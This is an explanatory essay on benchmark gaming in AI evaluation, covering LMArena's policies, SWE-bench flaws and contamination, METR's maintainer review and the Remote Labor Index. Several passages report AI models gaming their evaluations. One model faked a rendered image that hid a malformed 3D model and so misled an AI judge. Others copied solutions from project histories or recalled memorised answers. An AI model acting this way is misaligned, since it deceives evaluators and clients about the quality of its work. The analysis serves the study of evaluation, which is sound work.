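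LMArena objected that the 112% gain did not come from human votes. It was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge, so it does not show a gain of that size on LMArena itself. "The Leaderboard Illusion" had noted that ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with LMArena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The paper's NeurIPS abstract is more careful than the original and states that the gain was on ArenaHard.

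LMArena's objection to AI judges has been weaker since July 2026, when the company introduced AutoEvals, which ranks models with its own AI judge. But that judge was trained on millions of visitors' preferences, so it should predict their votes better than an untuned GPT-4o.

Singh and colleagues interpret the results as overfitting, meaning that the model got better at Arena questions without getting better in general. The MMLU scores do suggest that the gains were narrow, but they show little harm. The version with 30% Arena data lost 2.1 percentage points, and the version with 70% lost only 0.6. If the Arena data were damaging the model's knowledge, the 70% version should have lost more. The paper's appendix describes the three scores as very similar.

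This comparison comes close to testing the claim of harm, because the three versions differ only in how much Arena data they learned from. But MMLU is a poor measure of how well a model does users' work. A model could keep its general knowledge while becoming long-winded or worse at following instructions, and a multiple-choice test would miss both. The training may also have made the model more useful to some people, since the questions came from real visitors who presumably wanted good answers.

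### What LMArena changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to stop companies from withdrawing scores, publish every variant's result and limit how many variants each provider may test. Willison wanted a footnote beside the top model showing how many variants its maker had tried and each one's score.

LMArena adopted less than this. In April 2025 it proposed that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be marked "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes. That September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it introduced a "preliminary" label. This label applies to any released model that visitors first tested anonymously, even if the company tested only one. It stays until the model has "enough" new votes, but the changelog gives no number.

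A quicker remedy would be to discard the private votes and recalculate the score. LMArena did something similar in July 2026, when it recomputed Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it gave no reason in the changelog.

LMArena's rules now address what Meta did. A company may get a score for a model shortly before its general release, but only if visitors can already use the model on the site and the company confirms in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released version differs, LMArena removes the model until it can test it again. The 30 April version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), already included these conditions. It also let companies choose a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) for their public models, an option the current version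 no longer mentions.

Since June 2025, LMArena has also kept a public list of the models it retires. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. Retiring a model can distort the ratings because the mix of questions changes over time and the model's record reflects only the earlier ones. The researchers simulated four invented models and found that retiring one halfway through changed the ranking.

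LMArena's commitment to sharing votes seems to have weakened. In its former *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it promises only "a fraction" of the site's data.

The current policy still lets companies test multiple variants, with no fixed limit. They may withdraw a variant before its test ends, and LMArena sends them the results privately. LMArena guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between public models, so up to 80% can include a private one. But once LMArena starts testing a public model, the company cannot stop the test or prevent publication of the score.

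LMArena has not adopted the requests to cap the number of variants or publish their scores. When a new model appears at the top, readers can tell from its "preliminary" label that visitors tested it before release, but not whether it was the company's only candidate or the best of 27.

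## Coding tests, Gemini 3 and Chinese open models

Most scores companies now advertise don't depend on human votes. On coding and mathematics benchmarks, a program checks each answer, so emoji and a friendly tone don't raise a model's score. These tests look harder to game than LMArena, but companies can also use the same automatic checking to train models, so by the end of 2025 critics were accusing them of benchmaxxing on these tests too.

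### Practising for a test without copying it

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the approaches that succeeded. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained that a company can build tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's and train on those, because RLVR needs only tasks and a way to check them, which any benchmark scored by a program has.

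A team preparing for a bug-fixing benchmark, for example, could collect thousands of old bugs from other software projects, undo each fix, and reward the model whenever its own fix passes the project's tests. A contamination check would not detect this training, which fits Karpathy's remark that "training on the test set is a new art form".

The model does acquire the skill, but people dispute how far it extends. Karpathy calls models "jagged" because he thinks they are brilliant near tasks that programs can check and sometimes foolish elsewhere. He says he lost trust in benchmarks in 2025, but he doesn't measure how misleading they are. He also credits RLVR with most of that year's progress, so in his view the same method produces both real gains and inflated scores.

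In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Apple researchers tested a related practice in a controlled experiment. They chose the web pages for a model's initial training by how closely the pages resembled practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, after removing text that overlapped with the real test questions. Models trained this way needed about half as much computing to match the accuracy of models trained on a strong standard selection. They improved on nine of the ten benchmarks, but "at the cost of broader capabilities". When the researchers matched pages to 39 other benchmarks instead, the models remained competitive on the original ten.

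This experiment is some of the most direct evidence for the claim that tuning for benchmarks harms models, but the researchers measured the lost breadth with other benchmarks rather than users' work, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones. The results also suggest that the damage comes from targeting a narrow set of tests, because models tuned for a wide set did well on tests nobody had targeted.

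### SWE-bench Verified

For most of 2025, SWE-bench Verified was the coding benchmark on which companies most wanted to improve their scores. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on a report of a bug or missing feature that a programmer later resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that resolves the problem. It gets credit only if the change passes every hidden test. Some of these tests fail on the old code and check that the problem is fixed, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

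OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed the faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some tests reject correct solutions and that models have seen some of the answers.

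To check the tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests also check for fixes to two others.

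Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, or 82 problems. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% were faulty, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that failed all 82 could score at most about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, so better programming could raise it only slightly.

The first evidence of contamination came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, for up to 15 turns. All three could recite details of some problems. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and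 the original fix, including the line numbers.

Bad tests lower the score of a model that solves the problem properly, while contamination raises the score of a model that has memorised the answer. Together they favour memorisation over skill, because a model that has memorised the original fix can also reproduce the function name the tests expect.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. This is plausible for the highest scores, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points came from memorization. Its evidence also doesn't show that any company deliberately trained for the test. Models could have seen the answers without anyone intending it, because the bugs and their fixes are in public projects that companies use to teach models programming.

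OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

The top score is suspicious. Engineers judged 34.1% of the problems to be broken. For 9.4% of all problems, the main fault was lax tests, which make a problem easier. About a quarter had faults that should make them harder or impossible, so a model that failed all of these could score no more than about 75%. Models scoring 80% must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by finding the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models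 copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Lambert (2026) similarly concludes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that companies have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for designing a meaningful test of the best models.

### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

Even perfect tests would miss some qualities programmers want in a fix, such as readable code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured this shortfall in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project, and merging one means accepting it.

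METR recruited four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models to 95 of the benchmark's problems, along with 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which were which. They accepted 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had accepted all of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the maximum, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

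After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of these were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug.

Models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems and does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has since built FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on it, up from 32.4% for its predecessor, according to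 the comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

Because of the gap METR found, a score of 60% does not mean that a model can fix 60% of real bugs unaided. The gap is weaker evidence of benchmaxxing, because the tests never measured code quality, so it would exist even if no company had tuned for them. If companies had increasingly trained for the tests at the expense of everything else, the gap should have widened over time. It widened by an estimated 9.6 percentage points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the benchmark when they came out, it widened by an estimated 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

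The study does show that models with similar scores can differ in ways that matter to users. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the maintainers judged GPT-5's code to be substantially lower in quality.

### Gemini 3 and Claude 4

In Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that benchmark scores are now a poor guide to which model people will find useful. His main examples are Gemini 3 and Claude 4. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with excellent scores, commentators asked whether Google had retaken the lead. By February 2026, Lambert saw "effectively no impact at the frontier of coding agents", the programs that let a model edit files and run commands until it has finished a task. Anthropic's Claude 4, released in May 2025, scored only slightly better than its predecessor, and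 Lambert was at first sceptical of the company's bet on code. A month later, he thought the model's practical gains were large.

Lambert relies mostly on his own experience. In February he spent several days switching between Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. He judged Codex slightly better at finding and fixing bugs, based partly on what others had told him, but he preferred Claude. He had to describe mundane tasks in more detail for Codex, or it might skip files or put things in strange places. He also found Claude Code, the program through which he used Claude, more approachable.

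These are good reasons to choose Claude, but they have little to do with inflated scores. Codex may deserve a high score for solving hard problems and still lose customers because it needs more supervision. Google's weak position in coding agents could come from the software it built around Gemini, or from how late it started selling one. Lambert blames the benchmarks for measuring agents' work poorly, and does not accuse Google of tuning Gemini 3 for them.

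METR's results contrast with Lambert's account of Claude 4 as a small gain in scores and a large one in practice. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of solutions that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the number that maintainers would have accepted hardly changed. Both accounts may be right, since METR studied single attempts at small fixes (the human versions changed about 17 lines on average), while Lambert was describing long sessions with an agent.

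The software around a model can also raise its score. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that companies publish results for coding agents with very little information about the prompts, tools and number of attempts used. In September 2026, the published figures put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie did not think this ranking showed which model was best. Without the missing details, a reader can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from more help.

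### Chinese open-weight models

The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and people often suspect those companies of benchmaxxing because their models score so close to leading American ones. Many readers measure the gap with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests into one number. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) thinks this number hides too much.

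He presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus "slightly more on benchmarks" than the leading closed US labs, because they benefit from appearing to be right behind them. But he thinks the Chinese models are strong, and he calls it "incredibly naive and incorrect" to explain their standing by overfitting alone.

Lambert's explanation is partly about the market for training environments, the sets of tasks and checks that RLVR requires. The leading American labs pay enormous sums for new ones, and labs close behind, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects the Chinese labs to keep up on any test in the index as long as someone can build an environment that mirrors it. He expects them to struggle more with specialized work such as law and accounting, where useful training data is harder to get, though he admits the evidence is very limited.

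Lambert argues that the Chinese models are less robust than their scores suggest, partly from his experience using them. He finds that they handle long inputs less well than Claude or Codex and that he has to restart them more often. He also cites two tests on which open-weight models are far behind. In WeirdML, a model writes machine-learning programs for unusual datasets, and in ARC-AGI-2, it solves visual puzzles whose rules it has to infer. But he says the open models are unexpectedly strong on many other obscure tests.

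A poor result on an unfamiliar test could mean that a model's scores on familiar tests are inflated, or just that the model is weaker. Separating these explanations would require comparing an open and a closed model with equal scores on the familiar tests across many new ones. Two tests are too few for that. ARC-AGI-2 is also poorly suited to this comparison because its makers publish practice puzzles and American companies advertise their scores on it, so some of the closed models' lead there may come from practice too.

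Adoption can't settle the question either. Many companies would switch to an open model that was nearly as good and much cheaper, so a model can become popular because of its price. Others will stay with a closed model because they know the supplier or like its software.

### Progress outside the familiar tests

The broadest version of the charge is that much of AI's recent progress is an illusion. *AI in 2025*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, lists this among the arguments that the year's progress was not unusually fast. It describes the apparent gains as "an unknown mixture" of real improvement, hidden contamination and benchmaxxing.

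One way to test for benchmaxxing is to check whether newer models score higher than older ones built with the same amount of computing. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of thousands of open-weight models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated a ceiling that only 2% of models built with a given amount of computing exceed. If companies were getting steadily better at gaming a benchmark, newer models should score above the ceiling set by older ones.

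The ceiling barely moved between periods on four of the six benchmarks, but it kept rising on hard mathematics problems. This is evidence against growing inflation on the four stable tests, although the same amount of inflation in every period would also leave the ceiling unchanged. The comparisons end in March 2025, before most of the RLVR boom.

The rise in mathematics scores could reflect better training or narrower practice. Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in leading models' results on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, and found no clear evidence that it had inflated them. This is evidence against the idea that the models simply trained on the test questions, but it doesn't count against Karpathy's explanation.

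Aiming at a benchmark has also produced real advances. In 2012 a neural network beat its competitors at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark, which set off the deep learning boom. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

The best evidence against the broad charge comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, web apps and data analysis. No program can mark this work reliably, so human evaluators compare it with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

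| Model | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% |
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The first six figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the last three from Anthropic. Some of the increase is due to a better setup. From GPT-5.5 onwards, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized its work until it improved. But Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 with a similar setup, though it had a larger budget to cover its higher price. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year is too large for the setup alone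 to explain.

Gemini 3 Pro's result lends some support to Lambert's view that its excellent scores did not carry over to work as an agent. However, the comparison rests on very few successes: of the index's 240 projects, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on three and Opus 4.6 on ten. The two models also ran in different software.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge's overall success rate for the older models the Center had used to calibrate it matched the humans' rate, but for GPT-5.5 it reported 17.9%, compared with the humans' 6.25%. It still ranked the models almost correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges often can't use the software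 well enough to open it.

Companies now advertise their scores on the Remote Labor Index, so they have a reason to tune their models for it too. They could commission thousands of freelance projects for training, but if they used an AI judge like this one to mark the results, they would teach their models to produce convincing fakes. Human evaluators would be slower and more expensive, but a model that learned to satisfy them across many kinds of paid work would probably be more useful to clients.
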